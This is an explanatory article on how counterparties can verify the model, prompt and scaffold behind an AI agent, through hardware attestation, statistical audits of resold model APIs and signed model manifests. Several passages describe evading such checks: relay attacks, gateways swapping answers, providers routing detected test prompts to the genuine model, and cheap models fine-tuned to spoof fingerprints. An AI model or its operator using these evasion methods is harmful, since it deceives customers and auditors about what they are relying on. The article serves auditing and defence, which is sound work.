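# Attesting which model and software run behind an AI agent

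## What there is to check about an agent, and how remote attestation works

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. The software gives the model its instructions, runs the tools the model asks for, and repeats these steps until the task ends. Someone who deals with an agent over a network sees only its messages. Those messages may name a model, a version and a set of safety rules, but a cheaper model can produce the same text, so the messages alone can't prove which model is running. Remote attestation is a procedure by which a machine proves to a distant party what software it loaded. Engineers built it for laptops, phones and cloud servers before anyone wanted it for agents, and most of it works the same way for a language model as for a bank's server.

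Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent is negotiating an order of valves with a seller's agent. The seller's agent says it runs a specific version of a named open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). It also says that it has instructions not to invent stock levels, and that a filter stops it from revealing one customer's prices to another. The manufacturer is the counterparty, the party that deals with an agent and wants to check what runs behind it. What would the manufacturer have to verify before relying on these claims?

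### What can differ from the claim

One thing to check is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. A seller can save money by loading the weights of a smaller model, or can load a copy that it has trained further on its own sales transcripts. An operator can also change the numerical precision, storing each weight in 16 bits or compressing it to 8 or 4. Lower precision takes less memory and often runs faster, but it lowers quality by an amount that varies with the model and the task. Serving a different, smaller or more heavily compressed model than the one claimed is usually called model substitution. Sampling settings also affect an agent's behavior. A model produces probabilities for the next word or piece of a word, and settings such as temperature control how often the server picks an unlikely one, so an agent can negotiate steadily or erratically with the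 same weights.

The system prompt is the standing text that the model receives before any outside message, and here it holds the rule about stock levels. The scaffold is all the code and text around the model that makes it an agent, including the system prompt, the control loop, the memory, the handling of tool calls and, in this case, the price filter. The seller can delete a line from any of this without touching the weights. The agent may also use tools, such as a stock database or another company's freight service, and their results affect what it tells the buyer. The two firms may also communicate through a gateway, a server that passes messages between them. A gateway can rewrite a prompt, send easy questions to a cheap model, or return a stored answer from last week.

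*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes between the model, which is the trained artifact; the agent, which is one configured deployment of the model with a prompt and a set of tools; and the workload, which is the process now running on some host. Two deployments of the same weights count as the same model even if they behave differently. The paper places most identity-related weaknesses at the level of the agent, because someone can inject a prompt or steal a credential without changing the model. Identifying the model therefore answers less of the buyer's question than it might seem to. The paper also treats separately the authority that an agent holds on behalf of a person or firm. The buyer needs to know about that authority too, since an agent with flawless software may have no power to sell anything, but it has to be established through access tokens and contracts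 because software attestation doesn't cover it.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash, which is 48 bytes long for the common function SHA-384. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash. A buyer who knows the hash of a published model can therefore recognise the model's file without keeping a copy.

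A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the data. If it does, whoever holds the private key signed exactly those bytes. The check doesn't show that the signed information is true. The valve seller could hash its weights and its prompt, sign the hashes, send them to the buyer, and then run a different model or prompt.

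In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell gives the example of asking a colleague in the audience to run a program inside a protected environment because he does not trust the colleague to leave it alone. If the colleague says he has done so, Bursell cannot rely on that report, for the same reason. The report has to be signed with a key that the machine's operator does not control, which is why attestation starts from hardware.

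This hardware is usually a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that is isolated in hardware from the machine's operator and can report what was loaded into it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how, in many designs, a memory encryption engine encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it.

### Measured loading

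A measurement is a cryptographic hash of loaded code or data, recorded where later software cannot rewrite it. Each piece of software must hash the next piece before starting it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 9334, gives the example of a device with three layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader. The bootloader then starts and measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure an application. A malicious bootloader could report a false hash for the kernel, but its own hash is recorded before it runs, and it cannot alter that record.

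The record sits in a measurement register. Software cannot write a value of its choice into such a register. It can only extend it, by the rule

R_new = H(R_old || H(x))

where x is the component about to load, H is the hash function and || means joining two strings of bytes end to end. Microsoft's *PCR banks on TPM 2.0 devices* gives the same rule for the registers of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most PCs, and adds that the only way to reset the first 16 of them is to reset the TPM itself. Since the hash runs one way, as Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, point out, later software cannot remove a measurement.

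A toy example shows what the rule does. Suppose the hash of a number is the remainder after squaring it and dividing by 97, so that every hash fits in two digits. The seller's agent consists of three files, each represented by a four-digit number: the serving program is 4021, the system prompt is 1188 and the weights are 7353. The seller then deletes "do not" from one line of the prompt, which changes the prompt's number to 1189.

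| Component loaded | H(x), declared prompt | Register | H(x), edited prompt | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 00 | | 00 |
| Serving program | 93 | 16 | 93 | 16 |
| System prompt | 91 | 18 | 43 | 36 |
| Weights | 70 | 50 | 70 | 62 |

In the row for the declared prompt, for instance, 16 and 91 join to make 1691, whose square leaves a remainder of 18. The two runs agree until the prompt loads and differ from then on, even though the weights loaded afterwards are identical. A buyer who expects 50 and receives 62 knows that something differs. The order also matters, since loading the weights before the declared prompt would give 32.

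The toy hash is not secure. A seller whose register is at 62 could load one extra file, 0036, whose hash is 35. Hashing 6235 then brings the register back to 50. Because the register has only 97 possible values, anyone can find such a file by trial and error. A 48-byte register has 2^384 possible values, which puts the search out of reach, so the seller cannot repair the record afterward.

An auditor cannot tell from a final value of 62 which file changed, so the machine also keeps an ordinary log of the items it loaded, in order, with the hash of each. The log needs no protection of its own. As Microsoft explains, an auditor recomputes the register's value from the log and compares it with the actual value, and a match shows that nobody altered the log.

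An agent's weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes, and hashing them at every start would take too long, according to Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a public draft from the research organisation MITRE and two companies. They propose treating the weights as data. The owner encrypts the file so that decryption fails if anyone has altered it, and the machine records the resulting digest as evidence. Successful decryption shows only that the file is the one the key's owner encrypted, so a buyer who distrusts that owner still has to compare the digest with one from the model's publisher.

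The scaffold poses a different problem because much of its code is Python, which can fetch and load further scripts while it runs. Spina and colleagues warn that measurements taken at load time may miss these scripts. They recommend keeping system prompts and filter rules in separate configuration files. Each file then has its own hash, so an edit to a safety rule can be identified as such instead of only changing the hash of a large software image.

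### From a register to evidence

A buyer can rely on a register's value from a remote machine only if it arrives in a form that the seller could not have forged. Attestation evidence therefore consists of measurements and related facts signed with a key that the hardware protects. Engineers often call the signed document a quote.

Intel (2025) sets out the steps for TDX, its technology for isolating whole virtual machines. Software inside the isolated machine requests a report. An Intel-supplied module assembles the report from the machine's measurements, the module's own measurements and a value supplied by the requesting software. The processor then attaches a code that only it can compute. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, has the processor check that code. If the check passes, the enclave signs the report's contents with its own key, producing a quote that can be sent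 outside the machine.

The buyer has never seen the key that made this signature, but a certificate chain connects it to a key the buyer already accepts. Each certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain holder, and the next certificate up does the same for the signer's key. On Intel's processors, another enclave certifies the quoting key, using a key that Intel has certified. On AMD's processors, according to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the chain runs from AMD's root certificate through an intermediate one to the individual chip's key, which signs the report. The chip derives this key from its own secret and its firmware version numbers, so updating the firmware changes the key.

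The chain must end at a key that the buyer trusts without proof, called the root of trust. This key need not belong to a chip vendor. Spina and colleagues distinguish evidence that leads directly to the chip vendor's root from evidence that passes through a checking service, which either the cloud provider or the chip vendor may run. A single server can use both, with a processor report that anyone can check against AMD's public certificates and a graphics-chip report that arrives as a token from the vendor's online service. The researchers decline to rank the arrangements, which seems right, but a buyer who distrusts the seller's cloud provider should want to know which one the seller uses.

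#### Freshness

A genuine quote from last month still carries a valid signature. To rule out replay, the buyer sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce, with the request, and the machine includes it in the signed evidence. If the same number comes back, somebody produced the signature after the buyer chose the nonce. Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives, signed timestamps and identifiers that a central service hands out periodically, but timestamps require a trustworthy clock, and many TEEs don't contain one.

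The nonce shows only that the quote was signed recently. The measurements in the quote may be weeks old, taken when the machine started. This is normal and often acceptable, as long as the buyer doesn't assume that a new quote means the machine has just been inspected.

#### Key binding

Even fresh evidence does not show that the attested machine is the one answering the buyer. In a relay attack, the seller keeps one machine running the declared model and prompt, forwards the buyer's nonce to it, passes its quote back, and answers every actual message from a cheaper machine. Key binding defeats this attack by placing an encryption or signing key inside the evidence, which ties a session or an answer to the attested machine.

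In practice, the protected software generates a key pair when it starts, keeps the private key inside the TEE and has the hardware include a hash of the public key in the report. Edgeless Systems does this in its product Contrast, where a field that AMD leaves free for the software's use holds a digest of the buyer's nonce and the machine's public key for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The buyer compares the key in the evidence with the key at the other end of its connection. If they match, a cheaper machine cannot be answering in its place, because that machine lacks the private key.

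#### Comparison with reference values

The checker must also confirm that the measurements are the right ones by comparing them with reference values, which are the expected measurements, taken from a trusted source. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* shows that the build tool for Nitro Enclaves, the isolated environments of Amazon's cloud service, prints the expected values once it has packaged the software. If only the seller runs that tool, the buyer still has to trust the seller. The buyer can avoid this if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who repeats it from the source code gets the same bytes, or if every released version must appear in a public log.

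A checker has to compare settings as well as hashes. An AWS enclave started in debug mode, which lets the operator look inside, still produces a validly signed document, but AWS fills its registers with zeros. Intel and AMD reports include firmware versions and a debug setting. A checker that verifies the signature but skips these fields can accept a machine that protects very little.

### Who does the checking

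RFC 9334 names the roles in remote attestation. The attester is the machine that produces evidence. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values under some policy and issues a result, which the relying party uses to decide, for example, whether to send an order. The verifier also relies on an endorser, typically the chip maker, to vouch for the hardware, and on a reference value provider to publish the expected measurements. In the valve negotiation, the seller's server is the attester and the purchasing firm is the relying party. The firm can act as its own verifier or pay a specialist to do it.

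Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to route the messages. In the passport model, the seller's server sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to any customer who asks. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the customer, who forwards it to a verifier of the customer's choosing. A customer can also combine the two by returning its verifier's result to the server, which can then show it to other customers.

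The choice matters for agents that deal with many unfamiliar parties. A passport saves work, since a hundred buyers can reuse one result and need to understand only the verifier's format instead of every chip maker's. But the result may be old, and it depends on a verifier that the seller picked. A buyer that does not trust that verifier can refuse the result, and then there is no deal unless the seller obtains a result from another verifier. The background check lets the buyer supply its own nonce and apply its own policy, but it discloses more, including software versions that an attacker could target. Birkholz and colleagues advise attesters to send sensitive evidence only to verifiers they trust.

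### What the different kinds of hardware isolate and measure

A TPM protects only its own keys and registers, while the workload runs in ordinary memory that the operator can read and change. The TPM records hashes that firmware and boot software send it rather than taking measurements itself, typically with separate registers for the firmware's code, the firmware's data and the boot manager. On a rented machine, some of those registers may carry no information. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* describes a virtual TPM whose first two registers always hold constant values, so that Amazon can update the earliest boot code without breaking its customers' checks.

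Intel has two designs, SGX and TDX. SGX protects an enclave, a region of memory belonging to a single program, and measures the code and data loaded into it at creation. TDX protects an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, from the host software that manages it. One TDX register records the machine's initial contents, which Intel says are typically little more than the virtual firmware, because most of the code is loaded later. Software inside the machine can add measurements to four more registers as it loads the rest. A buyer who checks only the initial measurement therefore learns which firmware the virtual machine started with, but nothing about the model. Under TDX, the later registers contain only what the earlier software put there, so Bursell's talk gives a fair but simplified picture when it describes the chip as hashing every bit of the memory in use.

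AMD's SEV-SNP also protects whole virtual machines. Its report has a single field for the measurement taken at launch, but vendors can make that measurement cover many components. In a Secret Network product, it covers the firmware, the kernel and its start-up options, the file systems, and the file that lists the application's containers (packaged programs).

Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that a customer splits off from a rented server. Separate registers cover the whole image, the kernel, the application, the rented server's access role, its ID number, and the certificate that signed the image. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* explains that Amazon's own hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, produces the attestation document, and that the certificates lead to an Amazon root. The cloud provider is therefore the root of trust, and no independent chip maker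 vouches for the attestation. The root certificate lasts 30 years, while AWS says the certificates for individual enclaves expire three hours after issue.

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends isolation to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models, such as the H100 and H200. According to Spina and colleagues, the GPU's report includes its model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether the confidential mode is on. None of these is a hash of the weights. The GPU report has to accompany evidence from the CPU's TEE, where the software that loads the weights can measure them. Both should derive from the same nonce so that nobody can pair a good CPU report with a GPU from another machine. A server with eight GPUs must produce eight such reports, and it fails attestation if any of them fails.

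### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The agent is attested" can mean that the hardware is genuine, that particular code was loaded on it, or that a particular answer came from that code. Each of these can be true even if the next one is false.

The certificate chain is evidence that the hardware is genuine. Intel tells customers that TDX attestation lets a remote party confirm that a virtual machine uses TDX isolation and that every component of the trusted computing base (the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold) is up to date or at an expected level. This assurance depends on the chip's keys staying secret, which physical attacks have put in doubt. A seller can also pass this check and still do almost anything, such as rent a genuine machine and load a small model with no price filter.

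To check the claim that this code was loaded, a buyer needs the measurements, reference values from someone other than the seller, and a list of the parts the measurements cover. For the valve seller, they might cover the serving program, the weights and the system prompt, but not the freight service, which runs on another company's computers, or the temperature, if each request can set it. A match also describes only the moment of loading, so an attacker who breaks in an hour later does not change those measurements. Spina and colleagues therefore want repeated checks of the running system, by default every 60 seconds, but admit that even these miss an intruder who stays within the expected pattern of activity. Proof of what an agent is also cannot guarantee that it will behave well because, as Otsuka and colleagues observe, the same weights can give different outputs for the same input.

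Key binding can show that an answer came from the attested code, but only if the key in the evidence is the one used for the buyer's own connection. Commercial services often break this binding unintentionally. Many load balancers, web firewalls and content delivery networks end the buyer's TLS connection at their own server and open a second one to the attested machine. The buyer then sees the gateway's key, which isn't in the evidence, and the gateway can read or replace every message. Spina and colleagues think this affects most real deployments. The simplest fix is a load balancer that forwards the connection without decrypting it, but it then can't route by web address or inspect requests. If a firm needs those functions, the buyer and the attested machine can set up a second encrypted channel inside the first, with its own key in the evidence.

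The attested software can also sign each answer with a key contained in the evidence, a use Bursell mentions for such certificates. For two firms making a contract, signing has an advantage over an encrypted connection because the buyer can store the signed answer with the evidence and show both to an arbitrator months later. The signature should cover the buyer's request as well as the reply. Otherwise a gateway could answer a question about one valve with a true statement about the stock of another.

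## Resold model access: testing from outside whether the model is the one sold

Remote attestation works only if the seller runs suitable hardware and provides the evidence. Commercial model services mostly return only text. The valve seller may itself depend on such a service. If its agent gets answers through a reseller's API (the interface through which one program sends requests to another), the valve seller can name its model in good faith and still be wrong. It can check only by sending questions and studying the answers. Since 2024, researchers have learned a good deal about how much this reveals.

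### An audit of three resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. These services sell access to models such as GPT-5 under the reseller's own credentials and don't document where they send requests. Customers use them because the official services cost more or don't sell in their country. Starting from code published with papers at two 2024 conferences, the researchers found 17 such services and 187 academic papers that had used them. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

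Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three of the popular providers, which they call A, E and H. They tested eight models at each: three from OpenAI, three from Google and two from DeepSeek. This gave 24 endpoints, each being one model at one provider. For comparison, they sent the same questions to the developers' official APIs.

The gap between official and resold access was largest for Gemini-2.5-flash. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, it answered 83.82% correctly through Google's API and about 37% through each reseller. On a legal reasoning task, the resellers scored 40 to 43 percentage points below Google's API. Reseller A also scored 40 points below the official service with Gemini-2.5-pro on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Reseller E averaged 2.64 points below the official services on mathematics and science, so some resellers provide roughly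 the service they advertise.

The resold models also differed from the official ones in safety behavior. The researchers sent harmful requests in disguised form and had another model score how harmful the answers were. With one disguise, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through Google's API and about 0.67 through the resellers, so anyone who studied the resold version would have underestimated the risk from the official one. Some differences went the other way, but they were tiny. For example, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through reseller A and 0.02 through the official API.

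Zhang and colleagues used model fingerprinting, which identifies a model from regularities in its answers. Their tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of crafted questions and measures how far the answers are from those of each model in a database. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) were closest to a model other than the one sold. Three more matched the right model, but at a distance over 25% greater than the official API's. In a trial on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. With 3% of honest endpoints wrongly flagged, perhaps one of the eleven mismatches would be a false alarm.

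Six of the eleven pointed to a weaker model. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The other five pointed to a different release or a larger model in the same family, such as GPT-5 sold as GPT-5-mini, which a reseller has no obvious reason to do. The GPT-5 matches are also puzzling, because those two endpoints scored only 2.22 and 7.78 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, and a model with nine billion parameters should score much lower. The resellers may have sent different requests to different models, or the fingerprint may have been wrong.

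Zhang and colleagues treat lower accuracy, erratic response times and odd answer lengths as evidence only that an endpoint fails to reproduce the official service. They refer to substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then they do not claim to have proved it or to know the operator's intent. The distinction matters because a customer who checks only the model's identity can miss a large drop in performance. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers, but its score on the medical questions fell by 47 points. The researchers guess that the resellers served the genuine model with a reduced reasoning budget.

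### Why a provider substitutes

The most obvious motive for swapping models is money. Reseller A charged the official GPT-5 price for what looked like GLM-4-9B. Reseller H charged 9% more than the official GPT-4o-mini price for what looked like Qwen2.5-7B, another small open-weight model. Customers may not notice such a swap. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.93% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 44.61% for GPT-4o-mini. The two differed clearly only on the harder AIME questions, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%.

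Providers that don't intend to deceive customers also have reasons to change the model they serve. Compressing the weights (quantization) cuts costs, and a smaller model usually starts its answer sooner. Load balancing can also change which model answers. Eleven of the 17 resellers ran on open-source gateway software that routes requests among suppliers and automatically retries failed ones. If the operator has listed a second model as a fallback, the gateway can switch to it without telling the customer whenever the first supplier is busy.

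### Comparing two batches of answers

A customer who can also get answers from a trustworthy copy of the model faces a standard problem in statistics: do two batches of samples come from the same distribution? Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the problem this form. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to the reference copy, several times each, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The test then computes a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

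MMD = E[k(P, P')] + E[k(Q, Q')] - 2 E[k(P, Q)]

P and P' are two reference answers to the same prompt, Q and Q' are two API answers, and E means the average. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose two reference answers agree on average at 12 positions out of 50, two API answers at 14, and a reference answer and an API answer at 9. The MMD is then 12 + 14 - 18 = 8. If the same model produced both batches, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be near zero. To judge whether 8 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the labels "API" and "reference" a thousand times, recompute the MMD each time, and flag a mismatch if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

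With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. For swaps between entirely different models, the power was 100% except within the Llama family, where it was about 75% for the pairs Gao and colleagues single out.

They then audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, and the paper discloses the connection. An endpoint can also fail without a swapped model, because compression, watermarking or a badly implemented sampling setting can change the output distribution.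 Only two of the nine companies disclosed any such optimization.

### Ranking each answer against a local copy

The MMD test counts matching character positions, so a small formatting difference can trigger a misleading alarm. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test raised an alarm every time on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, because a missing space at the start of each answer moved every later character by one position. With the space restored, the alarm rate fell to 21%.

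Their own test, published in June 2025, looks at how probable the words are. For each of 100 prompts the auditor takes one answer from the API and 100 from a local copy of the claimed model. At every position the local copy ranks its whole vocabulary from the most to the least probable token. An answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens it contains. The API's answer then gets a place among the local ones:

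r = (local answers with a lower score + U × local answers with an equal score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. An API answer that scores higher than 97 of the 100 local answers gets r = 0.97. If the API serves the claimed model, its answers are equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so the 100 values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread:

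w² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i - 1)/(2n) - r_i)²

where n is the number of prompts and r_i is the i-th smallest value. If most values bunch near 1, because the API's answers keep using words that the claimed model finds unlikely, w² is large.

Zhu and colleagues plotted how often each test detected a substitute model as its share of the answers rose from 0 to 100%. They used the area under this curve as the test's score, so a score near 1 means detection at almost any share. Against 4-bit versions of three models, the rank test scored 0.39 to 0.64 and MMD scored 0.21 to 0.63. Against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test scored 0.049, about the same as guessing with a 5% false-alarm rate. A provider that moves from 16 bits to 8 will probably go unnoticed. Hidden system prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90.

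### When only a tenth of the answers come from another model

A provider may send only some requests to a cheaper model, but an auditor can still detect this if enough of the substitute's answers are recognisable. Suppose the provider diverts 10% of requests and the auditor collects 200 answers. About 20 will come from the substitute, usually between 12 and 28. Suppose also that the auditor's test flags 60% of the substitute's answers as odd, and 1% of genuine ones. An honest endpoint will then produce about 2 flagged answers in 200, and rarely more than 5. The dishonest one will produce about 14, so an alarm set at 6 or more will catch it nearly every time.

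Honest providers also differ in their settings, which they usually don't document. One raises the temperature, another penalises repeated words, and a third adds a default system prompt. Suppose one of these settings pushes 6% of genuine answers past the cutoff. An honest endpoint with that setting produces about 12 odd answers, so an auditor must tolerate around 18 to avoid accusing it. The dishonest endpoint, running at ordinary settings, still produces 14, so it now escapes detection about nine times in ten, although its twenty substituted answers are as odd as before.

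Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a method published in October 2026, try to bring that tolerance back down. They start from the observation that settings mostly shift all the answers together, whereas substitution adds individual odd ones. The auditor runs the claimed model over each returned answer and computes the surprisal s_t(T) of every token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it at temperature T. Some surprise is normal. The score therefore subtracts the expected surprisal H_t(T) and divides by the standard deviation of the total:

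z(T) = Σ (s_t(T) - H_t(T)) / √(Σ σ_t²(T))

where σ_t² is the variance of the surprisal at position t. If the model expects an answer to have a total surprisal of 25, with a standard deviation of 6, and the total is 46, then z = 3.5.

The auditor tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the sum of the batch's z scores is closest to zero. This removes the shift caused by a higher temperature and part of the shift from other settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor generates genuine answers locally under 16 to 19 plausible configurations. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that 95% of simulated honest audits do not exceed, then uses the largest of these counts as the threshold. For 200 answers, the thresholds were between 5 and 8.

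Mei and colleagues tried this on two claimed models, with real API answers from six substitutes. These are the detection rates for 200 answers of up to 400 tokens at the providers' default settings:

| Claimed model | Substitute | 5% substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
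| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Collecting more answers helps in the third row, where the detection rate at 10% substitution rises from 41% with 100 answers to 93% with 400. It doesn't help in the fourth row, where the substitute is the claimed model's previous release on its developer's own platform and the detection rate never rose above 7%. A provider that hasn't upgraded, or pretends to have upgraded, could pass this audit indefinitely.

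False alarms stayed at or below 6.9% on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints, but that rate depends on the auditor anticipating the right configurations. When the settings that penalise repetition were left out, the test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short answers. Mei and colleagues also recalibrated the MMD and rank tests to tolerate the same range of settings, and neither then detected any 10% substitution in the main short-answer trials. They adapted the rival methods themselves, so the comparison isn't neutral, but the result is what we would expect from the arithmetic above. An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU.

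Another way to make substituted answers stand out is to choose prompts on which models differ more. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random digits, because each model favors some digits and sequences over others. They also derive how many queries an audit needs. If genuine answers almost never cross the cutoff, the number is

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε q)

where ε is the substituted share, q is the fraction of the substitute's answers that cross the cutoff, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the fraud. With ε = 10%, q = 60% and δ = 5%, that is 3.0 / 0.06, or 50 queries. Halving the substituted share doubles the number. For closely related models, whose answers overlap heavily, the number grows with 1/ε² instead, and halving the share quadruples it. In a trial with 17 models and 80 queries, their test caught 30% substitution 85% of the time, with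 false alarms at 1.7%. The result covers 218 of 272 model pairs. Zhang, Zhang and Qin set the other 54 aside as too hard to separate, many of them close relatives.

### Providers who expect a test

A provider may also treat test queries differently from others. Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song found in April 2025, according to Zhu and colleagues, that a provider can evade detection by compressing the model, mixing in a substitute at random, or recognising benchmark questions and sending those to the genuine model. The MMD test is vulnerable to the last method because it sends the same prompt many times. The rank test and API-TAIL are harder to recognise because they need only one answer per prompt and can use ordinary user conversations. Eighty requests for random digits are easier to recognise. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider who knows exactly how it works. Such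 a provider could use the genuine model to answer the prompts most likely to expose the substitution.

A provider can also train a cheap model to imitate the expensive one it claims to sell. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, show that fine-tuning a weak model this way can spoof fingerprints and undermine model equality testing. A model that passes such a test may still do the customer's work poorly.

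Cai and his co-authors argue for trusted hardware because substitution at low rates is hard to catch. Their argument is strong, since an attested measurement of the weights is just as clear when a provider substitutes another model for 1% of answers as when it does so for all of them, provided that a bound key ties every answer to the measured machine. But the provider has to install the hardware, and most of the resellers that Zhang and colleagues found would not say who they were. Some checks need less cooperation. For example, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use a sampling seed shared with the provider to check the tokens it returns.

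### Reference copies, prompts and scaffolds

Every test described here needs a reference for comparison. The rank test and API-TAIL need the claimed model's weights, or at least its token probabilities, which in practice limits them to open-weight models. For a closed model sold through a reseller, the developer's official API can serve as the reference, as it did in the audit of shadow APIs. Nobody outside the developer has a reference for the official API itself. Customers can compare its current answers with earlier ones, which may reveal a change but can't show whether the original claim was true.

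Agents are also harder to test because some services return only the tool call when a model calls a tool, and drop the surrounding text. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore look at which tool a model picks when several would work equally well, such as three differently named tools for creating a calendar entry. With 20 choices, each repeated 50 times, their test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models. When they added system prompts to genuine models, as providers often do, the tool-choice test wrongly reported substitution in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for the MMD test and 53% for the rank test.

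The valve seller could run some of these tests on its reseller. The manufacturer on the other side of the negotiation would have a much harder time, because it can reach the model only through an agent whose scaffold controls what reaches the model and what comes back. It can't offer the model a choice of calendar tools, and it doesn't know the system prompt it would have to give a reference copy for a fair comparison.

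Even with direct access, the tests would reveal little about the scaffold. AgentProv and API-TAIL aim to identify the weights regardless of the prompt. The rank test reacts to some hidden prompts, but an alarm doesn't reveal what the prompt says, or even that a prompt caused it. If the seller removes the filter that protects customers' prices, the answers change only when somebody asks about another customer's prices.

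## Signed model manifests and AI bills of materials

An auditor who tests a model through an API has to compare answers because the model stays on the provider's machines. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can check the files exactly, as long as the publisher has stated which files are genuine. Publishers can do this with a manifest, which is a signed list of files and their hashes. The main common format for AI model manifests is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

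### From the publisher to the user

Suppose the valve seller's agent runs an open-weight model. The publisher releases the model as a directory that holds the weights, split into large pieces called shards, and some small files, including a description of the network's layout and a chat template. The template combines the system prompt, the user's messages and the tool results into the single text that the model reads. Anyone who edits the template can add a sentence to every conversation without changing the weights.

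The publisher runs a signing tool on the directory. The tool hashes every file, lists each path with its hash, and signs the whole list at once. It writes the result to a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the tool that implements OMS, the list is formatted as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a general format for signed claims about files, and each statement contains the files' hashes and a claim about them.

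OMS lets publishers sign with a company certificate or an ordinary key pair. They can also use Sigstore, an open-source signing project, so they don't have to protect a long-lived key. The publisher logs in with an account such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that identity and records the signing in a public, append-only log. Users can check a proof that the entry is in the log, and the publisher can monitor the log for signatures that someone else made in its name.

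The seller's engineers download the model and run the verification command, specifying the identity of the expected signer. The tool checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the new hashes with the signed list. The serving program should load the weights only after these checks pass.

### A swapped shard and an edited template

The toy hash used earlier (square the number, divide by 97, keep the remainder) can show what the check detects. Suppose the model has four files, and an attacker who controls the download server has prepared replacements for two of them.

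| File | Published content | Hash in manifest | Attacker's content | Its hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shard 1 | 2046 | 81 | | |
| Shard 2 | 5170 | 65 | 5188 | 75 |
| Configuration | 3305 | 49 | | |
| Chat template | 6415 | 72 | 6416 | 02 |

If the attacker swaps shard 2, the engineers' tool computes a hash of 75, but the manifest lists 65, so verification fails. The edited template also fails, because its hash is 02 and the manifest lists 72. The attacker could change the hashes in the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match the list. The attacker could also sign the altered list with its own key. Every hash would then match and the signature would be valid, so the engineers catch this only because they told the tool whose signature to expect.

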